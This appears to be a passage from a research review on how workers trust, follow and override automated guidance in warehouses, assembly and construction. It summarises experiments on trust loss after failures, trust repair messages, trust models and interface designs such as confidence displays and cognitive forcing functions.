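People normally get faster as they repeat a task, but Enno Siemsen, one of the researchers, told The Badger Herald that the workers trained with augmented reality got worse once the instructions were gone. He called this rare evidence of breaking the learning curve. He compared the effect to satellite navigation, which can guide drivers through a city without teaching them how the streets connect.

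The researchers also asked the workers how to improve the production process. Company experts judged the suggestions from the workers with glasses to be significantly less useful. Guidance that makes new workers faster may therefore also make them less able to tell the company what is wrong with it. Siemsen suggested limiting the technology to some members of a team, or programming it to teach the task instead of dictating each step.

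The experiment was short and involved new tasks, so the workers failed to gain a skill rather than losing one. It does not show how years of guidance affect an experienced assembler. It also did not test whether workers who had learned less from the glasses would follow more wrong instructions, although that seems likely.

### Hazards outside the instructions

Correct guidance can also cause problems if it draws a worker's attention away from everything else. Chaudhari (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Human Centered Augmented Reality in Construction*, tested this on 100 construction workers with an average of ten years' experience. They fitted missing pieces of pipe and electrical conduit to full-size panels. Some worked from paper drawings, and others from a simpler or more detailed three-dimensional model shown in a Microsoft HoloLens 2 headset. The first 32 worked in a laboratory, and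 the rest used a mobile copy of the panels at three industrial sites.

Ninety seconds into the task, a researcher switched on a flashing red light that represented a gas leak. The workers knew to turn it off as soon as they saw it. Those with headsets took significantly longer to do so than those with paper drawings.

| | Paper drawings | Simpler model | More detailed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never noticed the light | 2.7% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
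| Noticed it but ignored it or forgot to turn it off | 10.8% | 9.5% | 17.1% |

Only six workers never noticed the light, so the differences in the first row could easily be due to chance. The comparison of response times is better evidence. It probably understates the effect of the headsets, because it excludes workers who failed to turn the light off, and they made up a larger share of the headset users than of the paper users.

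Many workers said the virtual model blocked their view of the panels, and Chaudhari observed headset users moving back and forth to see all of it. None of the workers had used an augmented reality headset before or received training with this one, so practice might reduce the problem. Older workers generally reacted more slowly, but in separate analyses of each group, this effect was significant only for the more detailed model.

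Chaudhari also found that more detailed models helped people finish the assembly faster and with fewer errors. A company that measures only how well people assemble the pipes could choose the version that leaves older workers slowest to notice a hazard. Real hazards may also be easier to miss than the one in the experiment, because the workers knew that a warning light might come on. A warehouse picker wearing augmented reality glasses would not be told to expect a pallet left in the aisle.

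## How trust falls after a visible failure and what restores it

Anyone who follows automated guidance for long enough will see it fail. A picker may be sent to an empty shelf, or a packer may learn that a lamp she boxed as instructed arrived broken. To study how such failures affect trust, some researchers ask people how much they trust the software, while others observe whether people keep using it. The two measures can give different results. Nearly all of these experiments took place on computer screens or in simulators, and none followed workers through a shift.

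### A faulty pump and a choice of forecaster

In 1992, Lee and Moray ran an influential early experiment with a simulated pasteurization plant. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental ones over three days, and rated their trust after each. On trials 26 and 40, a pump did not respond correctly. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that trust rose slightly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

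In a 1994 study, Lee and Moray found that people used the automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves to do the task, and switched to manual control when they trusted themselves more. An experienced packer who doubts the box size on the screen may therefore choose another, while a new packer with the same doubt uses it because she trusts her own guess even less.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named algorithm aversion in *Algorithm Aversion: People Erroneously Avoid Algorithms After Seeing Them Err*. In five forecasting studies, including predictions of business students' performance, participants chose whether to tie their pay to an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. Avoiding it therefore lowered their pay on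 average.

These participants made a real choice, which is stronger evidence about reliance than a trust rating. But they chose one forecaster for all later forecasts, whereas a picker decides again at every shelf and can often check an instruction before acting on it.

One possible reason for such a strong reaction is that people expect automation to be perfect. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a 2025 paper on automated decision aids, describes this expectation and notes that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is. Someone who expects a colleague to make occasional mistakes may treat the same mistake by software as a sign that the software does not work.

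### How much trust one failure costs

Two faults in 50 trials are too few to show what makes some failures more damaging than others. Yang, Schemanske and Searle therefore used an aid that often failed. Their 75 participants, with an average age of 23, studied 150 pictures. Then, for each of 40 pairs, they chose the picture they remembered, received the aid's recommendation and gave a final answer. The computer told them whether that answer was right, and they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and participants knew only that it was imperfect.

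| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

One piece of wrong advice lowered trust about as much as three pieces of right advice raised it, so trust would hold steady if the aid was right roughly three times in four. Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues found a similar threshold in a separate experiment, where trust tended to rise when a system was more than about 70% accurate and fall when it was less accurate.

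The small changes added up. After 40 pairs, average trust was 57 in the group with the 70% aid, 74 with the 80% aid and 82 with the 90% aid.

People gave the aid more credit when it corrected them than when it agreed with a right answer they had already given. Yang and colleagues call this a contrast effect. Wrong advice also seemed to reduce trust more when the participant's own first answer had been right, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). If the pattern holds in packing, a veteran packer who could choose most boxes herself would give the software little credit for getting them right.

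The final result also affected trust. When a participant's first answer was right and the aid's advice was wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if the final answer was wrong and 3.7 if it was right. Yang and colleagues see this as outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out. But participants who ended up wrong had dropped a right answer because of the aid, while those who ended up right had ignored it, so some of the extra loss may come from having been misled rather than from the result itself.

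On either explanation, a packer who corrects a wrong box size should lose less trust in the software than one who uses the box and later hears that the lamp inside broke. A usable override might therefore limit the loss of trust as well as the damage. In many warehouses the packer never hears about the lamp, so her trust stays higher than it should.

### Early, late and serious errors

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, varied when an error came and how serious it was. In September 2024, 364 people took part online, playing either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children. Each saw an AI system classify 14 images. In most groups the system made one mistake, on the first image, the last image or a random one. In the other groups it made none.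 Every mistake was a false alarm, meaning the system flagged something harmless as dangerous.

Participants rated their trust once, at the end, on a five-point scale. Average trust was lowest, at 2.72, among those who saw a serious error on the last image, compared with 3.35 among those who saw a minor error there. Excluding the groups that saw no mistake weakened the evidence that the effect of an error's severity depended on its timing (p = 0.08).

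A late, serious error lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military role and 0.55 in the social media role, compared with seeing no error. Only the military drop was statistically significant, so Freel and colleagues conclude that such errors are especially damaging when the stakes are high. The experiment gives little support for that conclusion, because with about 23 people in each of the 16 groups, the difference between the two drops could easily be chance.

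The timing result also depends on when people rated the system. Those who saw the error first had watched 13 correct classifications since then, while those who saw it last had watched none. A survey at the end of a shift would have the same bias, because a failure at 4 p.m. would affect ratings more than one at 9 a.m.

Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, measured trust and reliance repeatedly while people judged legal cases with an algorithm's advice. Reported trust fell after both early and late errors and soon recovered, but reliance on the advice fell significantly only after early errors. Freel and colleagues also cite work by Rossi and others in which severe errors by a companion robot damaged trust more at the start of an interaction than at the end.

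These findings are compatible because a recent error strongly affects the trust people report, while an early one can decide whether they start using the software. When a company introduces new guidance, wrong item measurements in the first week can therefore discourage workers from using it, even if its average performance over the first year would be excellent.

### False alarms and misses

Some software also warns of problems, and it can fail by giving a false alarm or by missing a real problem. Researchers who study alarms call acting on a warning *compliance*. They use *reliance* more narrowly than usual, to mean not intervening while the alarm is silent.

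Suppose a scale at the packing bench beeps when a parcel's weight does not match the order. If it often beeps at correct parcels, the packer will stop opening the parcels it flags. If it often fails to beep when an item is missing, she will start checking parcels that passed. Her trust might fall by the same amount in both cases, but in the first she checks too little and in the second she does extra work.

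The two effects are not fully separate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that an aid prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, whereas one prone to misses seemed to reduce only reliance. False alarms also harmed overall performance more. A false alarm is easy to notice because the packer opens the box and finds nothing wrong, while a miss may stay hidden until a customer complains. Freel and colleagues tested only false alarms, so their results may not apply to missed dangers.

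### Slips, freezes and wrong objects

Robots can fail in more ways than on-screen software can. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm meant to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 of their $10 payment on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers combined these into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot).

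The first video showed a success, a failure, or a failure followed immediately by a success. For viewers who saw only a failure, the score changed as follows.

| Failure in the first video | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 |
| Froze for 15 seconds, then gave up | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 |

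The evidence that these failures differ is weak, because the result narrowly missed the researchers' significance threshold after they corrected for multiple tests. The pattern is still plausible because, in written answers, some participants gave the robot credit for moving the wrong object skilfully, and others did not see a failure. Of those who watched the thermos go into the bin, 42% said the robot had done its task.

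In a warehouse, the order of seriousness is nearly the reverse of this. A frozen screen delays a picker by about a minute and she notices it, while an instruction to take the wrong item, given with no sign of a fault, sends the wrong goods to a customer. If workers react as these viewers did, they will lose the most trust after failures that look clumsy and the least after some that do more harm.

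The bets involved money, so they are closer to reliance than a questionnaire rating is. But the viewers could not stop or correct the robot, though a worker beside it might be able to.

### When the software improves and trust does not

An experiment at Dalhousie University in Canada suggests that fixing software after a run of failures may not restore trust in it. Participants made 300 decisions with an automated aid that was right 50% of the time at first and 100% by the end. According to the university, participants' trust in the aid fell throughout, even after it had become perfect.

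Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues published the experiment in 2024 as *Trust with Increasing and Decreasing Reliability*. A second group used an aid whose reliability fell from 100% to 50%, and their trust fell too. No participants learned whether their answers were right, so those who had dismissed an improving aid in the first 50 trials had little reason to look at it again and no easy way to notice the improvement.

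The same laboratory then ran two follow-up experiments online, each with 80 people. Participants decided whether an image contained more blue or more orange, with the colors split 51 to 49. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) asked for an answer before and after the aid's recommendation so they could measure dependence, the share of disagreements in which a person switched to the aid's answer. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence in Dynamically Reliable Automation*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) told people the right answer after every trial.

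| Experiment | Told the right answer? | Reported trust | Behaviour or performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues | No | Fell in both groups | Performance followed the aid's reliability |
| Holland, Perry and Neyedli | No | Stayed flat in both groups | Dependence and performance followed reliability |
| Holland and Neyedli | Yes | Stayed flat, but higher in the group that began with a reliable aid | Performance followed reliability |

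The continuous fall in trust did not appear again, so that part of the original finding is less well supported. Trust did not rise in any of the three experiments as the aid improved, and feedback did not change this. In the last experiment, people who had started with a perfect aid still trusted it more than the other group did, even though it was no better than chance by the end.

The researchers interpreted the results as a sign that people can depend on automation without trusting it more, but the behaviour has a simpler possible cause. An accurate aid disagrees with a person mostly when the person is wrong, and people are probably less sure of their wrong answers. They could therefore switch to the aid's answer more often as it improved, without noticing the improvement. Performance is even weaker evidence, because someone who follows a fixed share of the advice will score higher when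 the advice is better.

Packers may not notice when a company corrects its item records. Those who learned to ignore the software's box sizes may still be ignoring them months later.

### A simple model of loss and recovery

A small model shows how a few assumptions shape the path of trust. Let trust run from 0 to 1. In this illustration, each success closes 5% of the gap to full trust, and each failure removes 30% of current trust:

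- after a success, new trust = trust + 0.05 × (1 − trust)
- after a failure, new trust = 0.70 × trust

When a picker with trust of 0.80 reaches an empty shelf, her trust drops to 0.56. This leaves a gap of 0.44 to full trust, and each success shrinks that gap by 5%. After *n* successes, her trust is 1 − 0.44 × 0.95ⁿ. This is 0.796 after 15 successes and 0.806 after 16, so she needs 16 successes to regain her earlier level of trust.

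These numbers are invented, and the penalty for failure is too large to match Yang and colleagues' participants. When software is right 90%, 80% or 70% of the time, modelled trust settles at an average of 0.60, 0.40 or 0.28 respectively. The participants' averages after 40 pairs were 0.82, 0.74 and 0.57. A 30% penalty may suit rare, startling faults like those in Lee and Moray's plant better than the errors of an aid that everyone expects to be wrong now and then.

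Guo and Yang developed a model that represents trust as a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*. Average trust is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). Each success adds a fixed amount to *a*, and each failure adds a different amount to *b*. Researchers estimate these amounts and the starting values of *a* and *b* from people's trust ratings. Yang and colleagues report that the model predicts trust more accurately than earlier models.

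To compare the two models, suppose a picker starts with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, which gives trust of 0.80. Each success adds 1 to *a*, and each failure adds 4.3 to *b*. One failure lowers her trust to 8 ÷ 14.3, or 0.56, as before, and she needs 18 successes to return to 0.80. For a picker with ten times the experience (*a* = 80 and *b* = 20), the same failure lowers trust only to 0.77. In the fitted model, trust becomes steadier with experience, whereas in the simple model the thousandth failure lowers trust as much as the first.

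The models also differ in how the timing of an error affects trust. Suppose software gives 14 instructions, one of them wrong, to someone whose trust starts at 0.80. In the simple model, trust ends at 0.77 if the error comes first and 0.63 if it comes last. In the beta model, it ends at 0.77 either way, because the order of the additions doesn't change the total. Freel and colleagues' averages for first and last errors were nearly equal, at 3.11 and 3.01, which fits the beta model. Their result for serious late errors fits the simple model better, though neither model accounts for severity.

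People also differ widely in how their trust changes, which an average path does not show. Guo and Yang found that some participants updated their trust steadily, much as the two researchers had assumed in their model. Other participants' trust swung widely from trial to trial, and a third group distrusted the automation throughout.

Both models predict trust, but reliance can change much more abruptly. Suppose the picker follows the screen whenever her trust in it is above 0.50, her level of confidence in her own judgment. In the simple model, the first failure lowers her trust from 0.80 to 0.56, but she still follows the screen. A second failure straight afterwards lowers it to 0.39, and she stops. Four successes would bring her trust back above 0.50, but she won't see them if she no longer looks at the suggested locations.

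### Recovery through later successes

When people keep watching after a failure, good performance alone can restore much of their lost trust. In the robot betting experiment, everyone saw two successful videos after the first one. By then, 95% of participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5, although it had not apologised or explained anything. Violette and colleagues still found that the final score averaged 3.9 for people whose first video had shown only a failure, compared with 4.6 for the rest.

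A robot that failed and then immediately completed the task lost no measurable trust compared with one that succeeded the first time. A packing system could do something similar by offering the right box as soon as the packer rejects the wrong one.

Trust also recovers in settings closer to physical work. In *The more you know*, Kraus et al. (2019) measured trust repeatedly during automated drives in two simulator experiments. Trust rose over the first interactions, fell after a malfunction and recovered as the drive continued without further problems. *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust* (2026) reports the same sequence in two studies of an industrial robot that worked with people. The robot signaled its next move with eyes or arrows on a display. Trust fell after a wrong signal and rose again once the signals were reliable.

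In all of these experiments, participants kept using the machine after it failed, so they saw it perform well again. Outside the laboratory, a driver who has stopped following an app's suggestions doesn't see those later successes. To show him that the software has improved, a company could tell him after each shift how the suggested order of stops would have turned out, including on days when his own order was better.

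### Apologies, explanations, denials and promises

Waiting for a run of successes is slow, so researchers have also tested whether a message can speed up recovery. Esterwood and Robert, in *Having the Right Attitude* (2022), did this in a virtual warehouse. A robot brought boxes to 100 participants one at a time, and each participant checked the serial number before approving the box for shipping. The robot brought the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth of ten turns. After each error, it either stayed silent or gave one kind of message:

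- an apology, in which it said it was sorry for getting the wrong box
- a denial, in which it claimed to have picked the right box and blamed something else
- an explanation, which said only that the serial number was wrong
- a promise to do better and get the right box next time

How well the messages worked depended on participants' prior attitude to working with robots. Attitude mattered most for promises, and its influence was strongest after the second error. By then, participants who had heard a promise had already seen the robot break it.

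The study measured how far participants' reported trust fell, which may have had little to do with how much they relied on the robot. Participants could read the correct serial number on a monitor. They gained a point for approving a correct box, lost a point for approving a wrong one and lost nothing for rejecting a box. They therefore had good reason to check every box, however much or little they trusted the robot.

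Earlier studies had mixed results on whether a robot can repair trust with apologies, explanations or promises. In their review, Esterwood and Robert count three studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust, three in which it did not and one in which it made matters worse. Explanations worked in one study and failed in three. In one experiment, promises worked only when the robot also gave an explanation.

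Treating trust as one thing may cause part of the confusion. In the study where apologies did harm, they lowered people's opinion of the robot's performance but not of its integrity. In another study, a promise made after the robot had brought the wrong box made it seem better intentioned but no more capable. A picker who finds an empty shelf mostly wants to know whether the next location will be right, and she can't judge that from how well intentioned the machine seems.

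Repeated failures make trust harder to repair. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes another experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which none of the four messages fully restored trust after several violations. It adds that the errors may have come too close together for trust to recover in between.

In Webb and colleagues' own experiment, 38 people played a firefighting computer game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the player called for help, and the robot did not come for 30 seconds because it was helping someone out of the building. During the wait, it sent half the players only "I'm busy." It told the others that it could not come yet because it had to help someone evacuate first.

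| Average trust, out of 10 | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial drop in trust. It helped later, when trust among players who had received it returned almost to its starting level. Webb and colleagues suggest that people first react emotionally to a refusal and consider the reason afterwards.

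The benefit of the explanation is less clear in a longer questionnaire that players answered before and after the game. Scores fell by 6.4 points in the group without an explanation and 5.8 in the group with one. Webb and colleagues note that only the larger fall was statistically significant, but two falls of nearly the same size are poor evidence that the explanation made a difference. The game also could not show much about reliance, because players had to use the robot to put out some of the fires.

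The robot in this game had also made no mistake, because it had a better use for those 30 seconds. Its explanation corrected the false impression that it had erred. Automated guidance creates a similar impression when it sends a picker on a detour to keep an aisle clear for colleagues, and a short reason on the screen could help. Explaining a real error is different, since the explanation may confirm that the worker was right to lose trust.

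### Telling people about the limits beforehand

A company can also act before a failure happens. In their second driving experiment, Kraus et al. gave some participants fuller information about what the automated system could and could not do. Trust fell temporarily after a malfunction among the other drivers, but not among these participants. They already knew a failure was possible, so they presumably learned less about the system from it than someone who expected the system to work every time.

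A general warning may not be enough to make people check software carefully. All the engineering students in the spacecraft simulation had heard that their diagnostic aid could be wrong, but those who had also seen it fail checked it more thoroughly. A picker can't act on "The system may contain errors." A note that stock counts in the returns aisle are often a day old would be more useful, because she would know which counts to double-check.

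More transparent advice does not necessarily raise trust. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people who received it made correct decisions faster and reported less workload, but trusted the system no more than others did. Their trust depended on how reliable the system was. This is a good result, because an interface that raised trust regardless of the advice's accuracy would make people easier to mislead.

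### Whether to repair trust at all

The argument for repairing trust is that people overreact to failures. Participants in the forecasting studies gave up money by avoiding the better forecaster, and a packer who rejects every box size the software suggests after one broken lamp will waste cardboard and time for weeks. Her suspicion can also last long after someone has corrected the record that caused the error. If a message or demonstration persuades her to reconsider the software, she and the company both benefit.

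However, a worker who becomes more careful after a failure may be responding sensibly, because the failure is evidence about the system's reliability. An apology is easy for the company to make and does not make the next instruction any more likely to be right. The denial in the virtual warehouse was false, so any trust it restored would have come from misleading people. Freel and colleagues also worry about designers who arrange a system's outputs to end on a success, which could give users a better impression of the system than its accuracy justifies.

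Whether extra checking after a failure saves time depends on what caused the failure. Suppose a picker reacts to an empty shelf by checking the next 100 locations, at five seconds each, and that a wrong pick takes 15 minutes to fix. The checks take a little over eight minutes. In one warehouse, the failure was a fluke and only 1 location in 500 is wrong, so the checks save three minutes on average and she loses about five overall. In another, a faulty update has made 1 location in 10 wrong, and the same checks save two and a half hours. She can't tell from one empty shelf which warehouse she is in, so checking for a while is a sensible precaution. If an immediate apology persuaded her to skip the checks, she could lose more than two hours.

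This argument supports checking the instructions, not ignoring them all. If she ignored the next 100 instructions in the first warehouse and searched for the goods herself, she would lose far more than five minutes. The most useful message after a failure therefore helps her tell the two cases apart. "We recounted this shelf and the rest of the aisle was correct" gives her a reason to stop checking, while "Locations in this aisle may be wrong until noon" gives her a reason to keep checking and to trust the locations in that aisle less.

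A company can test whether a message sent after a failure improves workers' judgment of later instructions. It could give the message to a randomly chosen group of workers, then compare how they and the remaining workers respond to right and wrong instructions. The message has improved judgment if the workers who saw it follow more of the right instructions and still catch as many of the wrong ones. If they follow more of both, it has only made them more compliant. Esterwood and Robert and Webb and colleagues all judged their messages by reported trust, so neither experiment shows which effect a message would have.

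## Interface designs that change when people follow or override

An apology comes only after an instruction has failed, but other designs take effect while the worker is still deciding what to do. They tell her more about the instruction or give her a larger part in the decision. Researchers have tested most of them on people answering questions at a screen, and only a few on people who pick, carry or assemble things.

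### Showing how sure the software is

A picker's handheld could show "90% likely to be in stock" beside a shelf number. The display is meant to reduce both overreliance and underreliance, because the picker can check the doubtful locations and walk straight to the others. It helps only if items marked 90% are on the shelf nine times in ten.

Even accurate percentages can be hard to use. If a check takes five seconds and a wrong pick wastes 15 minutes, checking saves time whenever more than one location in 180 is wrong. A shelf marked 99% is wrong one time in 100, so the picker should check it, though most people would probably treat it as safe. A plain "check this shelf" message might be more useful to her, and would take time only where it appeared.

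Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested a confidence display in an online experiment with 199 adults in the United States. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. One version also stated its confidence when it was uncertain. People who saw this version did not perform significantly differently from those who saw only the explanation. Fewer than 50 people on average saw each design, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

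Experts may pay little attention to a model's score if they have plenty of other information. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran a field experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. Two equally accurate models scored each applicant from 1 to 10 and disagreed on more than 70% of them. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. Showing them the higher score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission.

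The scores rated applicants, not the software's confidence, and the officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read. A picker walking to a shelf has only the handheld to go by, so a number on it could affect her more.

### Explanations a worker can check

Explanations shown beside an instruction are meant to help people accept good advice and notice bad advice, but they can also make bad advice more convincing. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defending people against manipulative chatbots, reviews research in which explanations increased acceptance of wrong recommendations. It also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

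An explanation in physical work can therefore be judged by whether the worker can easily check it. If the software says "Small box: lamp is 20 cm tall", a packer can see at once that the lamp is taller than that. If it says "Small box: lowest total cost", she has to work out the costs herself. A driver may be able to check "Go west first: the shop closes at noon" from the sign on the door, but he can't easily check "This order saves 6 km over the day" without planning the whole route.

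A useful explanation takes only a second or two to read, but that time adds up over several hundred picks an hour. A company could show reasons only for instructions that look strange, such as a route that skips a nearby stop.

### Making people think before they follow

A **cognitive forcing function** is a step meant to reduce overreliance on advice by interrupting automatic acceptance of it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose.

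Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions in their meal experiment. In one, participants saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button. In another, they chose an answer first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. The third made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion. Results did not differ significantly between the three versions, so the results below combine them. They show how often participants chose the right ingredient to remove.

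| | Right, all meals | Right, when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing function | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing functions helped people resist wrong suggestions, but people with no AI still did much better on the meals where the AI was wrong. They made almost no difference to the overall score, which suggests that they made people less accurate when the AI was right. Since three suggestions in four were right, the averages imply that participants chose correctly on about 72% of the meals where the AI was right when they saw the suggestion at once, and about 67% with a forcing function.

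That estimated 5-point loss is uncertain, but it matters for software that is rarely wrong. If only one instruction in 50 were wrong, the same gains and losses would lower overall accuracy by about 4.5 points. Forcing functions therefore make the most sense where errors are common or dangerous.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The designs failed most clearly among people with a low "need for cognition", who do not much enjoy effortful thinking. People who do enjoy it also benefited most in the meal experiment, according to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*. Not everyone a company hires will enjoy effortful thinking, so the company should test whether a forcing step helps the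 workers who would otherwise check least.

Whether people see advice before or after making their own judgment may matter more than the delay. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged defendants in simulated criminal cases. Wrong advice from a supposed AI affected their judgments, especially when they received it before forming their own.

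An interface can also leave part of the explanation for the user to work out. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network, a simple version of route planning, and 210 who corrected short texts. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. But in a comparison described in *AI Watchdog*, partial solutions worked better than no explanation but reduced reliance on wrong answers less than complete solutions did.

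A 30-second wait before every pick would cut a warehouse picker's output from 420 picks an hour to about 93. If the wait came before only one pick in 50, she would still make about 393.

Deciding first could take much less time and effort in packing. The packer could reach for a box before the screen shows the software's choice, and stop to look again only if the two differ. The company could also learn from her first choices what she would do without the software, which an ordinary log doesn't record.

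### Letting people adjust the output

Adjustable guidance shows a recommendation that the worker can change, such as a box size with buttons for one size up or down. It is meant to reduce underreliance, because people may accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they have some control over it.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people in forecasting experiments were more likely to choose an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts, even slightly. Choosing the algorithm more often improved their forecasts, because it was usually more accurate than they were.

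People may choose an algorithm more often when they can adjust its recommendations, but still correct it poorly. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave 292 people an online prediction task in which they chose between a recommendation from an algorithm and one from an equally accurate person. Participants preferred the algorithm 66% of the time, and being able to adjust the recommendation raised their preference for it by 7 percentage points. However, they were less likely to intervene when the recommendation was least accurate, and adjustable recommendations led to less accurate decisions overall.

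Both results can be true. With an adjustment button, people who would otherwise ignore good software may start using it, which improves their decisions even if they adjust badly. The button does harm when people already follow the software and mainly use the button to make good recommendations worse. Sele and Chugunova say the balance depends on how reliable the software is, how expert the person is and whether they can see the information behind the recommendation. A packer often has the most important information because she is holding the item.

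An interface can also limit how far workers may adjust the software's choice. A packer who can go up by only one box size cannot waste much cardboard, but she also cannot choose a big enough box when the record lists a floor lamp as a desk lamp. A company could let her make small changes freely and ask for a reason for larger ones. Entering the reason should take only a few seconds, or she may use the wrong box to avoid it.

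### Building workers' forecasts into the advice

Software can also collect the worker's opinion before it makes a recommendation. Kawaguchi tested this in a field experiment with a drinks vending machine company (*When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, 2021). An algorithm recommended which drinks workers should put in the machines. Workers were reluctant to follow it, but did so more often when it took their own sales forecasts into account.

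Part of such an increase can occur simply because blending moves the forecast closer to the worker's own. If the algorithm forecasts that a machine will sell 40 bottles of iced tea and the worker expects 60, a blended forecast might be 50, which she is likely to accept more readily than 40. As with Alibaba's revised packing algorithm, higher compliance alone does not show that the advice improved.

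Whether blending improves a forecast depends on how much weight the worker's opinion gets. Suppose the algorithm's errors have a standard deviation of 10 bottles and the worker's have one of 20. If the errors are independent and average zero, and the algorithm gets a weight of *w*, the blended forecast has a standard deviation of

√(*w*² × 10² + (1 − *w*)² × 20²).

With equal weights, the combined forecast has an error of 11.2 bottles, which is worse than the algorithm alone. With a weight of 0.8 on the algorithm, the error is 8.9 bottles, which is better than either forecast alone. A worker's forecast can therefore help even when it is much less accurate than the algorithm's, if she knows things the algorithm does not and the software does not give her forecast too much weight.

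The extra time is spent collecting the forecasts. Asking a worker about a few uncertain products on each visit would be quicker than asking about every product in the machine. Packing software could similarly learn from packers' past corrections, without asking them anything extra.

### Help that adapts to the user's trust

Most interfaces treat suspicious and trusting users alike. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested assistance that changed with each person's current level of trust. Doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms, and people with university degrees answered science questions. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and then made a final choice. They then learned which answer was right and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

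When their first answer differed from the AI's, doctors without special help accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high, compared with 8% if it was lower. In these cases, they also rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% at other times.

The adaptive version gave reasons supporting the AI's answer when trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. The supporting reasons reduced underreliance by 13% to 31% when trust was low, and the reasons for doubt reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% when it was high. Always showing either kind of reason helped less, and always showing supporting reasons made doctors' decisions less accurate. People may learn to skim an explanation that appears with every answer.

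These comparisons are weaker evidence than an ordinary randomized comparison, because help early in a session could change whose trust was low later. The low-trust moments in two groups may therefore have involved different kinds of people. The groups were also small, with 20 doctors or 30 laypeople per version.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tried delays on the science questions. A 10-second pause after the AI's answer reduced overreliance when trust was high. When trust was low, a 10-second message falsely saying that the AI was doing extra thinking did not reduce underreliance.

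This would be difficult to apply in a warehouse, because a picker can't rate her trust after every shelf and a 10-second pause is longer than a fast pick. Srinivasan and Thomason tested five ways to estimate trust from earlier answers, such as the AI's accuracy over the last five problems, but none reliably identified moments of high or low trust. A company could instead respond to a specific event, which doesn't require estimating the picker's trust. For example, after she finds an empty shelf, the handheld could show when someone last counted the next few locations.

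### Choosing the next order

Some designs let workers choose a task before the software gives them an instruction to override. Researchers at Hasselt University in Belgium and their colleagues developed a system in which a picker who returns to the depot sees several orders and chooses the next one. Ordinary software might send a short picker to the top shelves, or someone with a fear of heights up to a high rack. *Comparative study on the effects of granting more decision autonomy* explains that managers could avoid such mismatches by always giving each picker the same kind of order, but that this can be boring and physically wearing.

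The researchers tested the system for three weeks in a working warehouse with 18 volunteers, comparing each picker's results with and without the choice. Psychological well-being rose significantly. Physical measures, including heart rate, improved but not significantly, and output stayed stable. *Involving order pickers in operational decisions*, by De Lombaert, Braekers and colleagues, reports a laboratory test of the same system with 165 participants, all students with a background in logistics.

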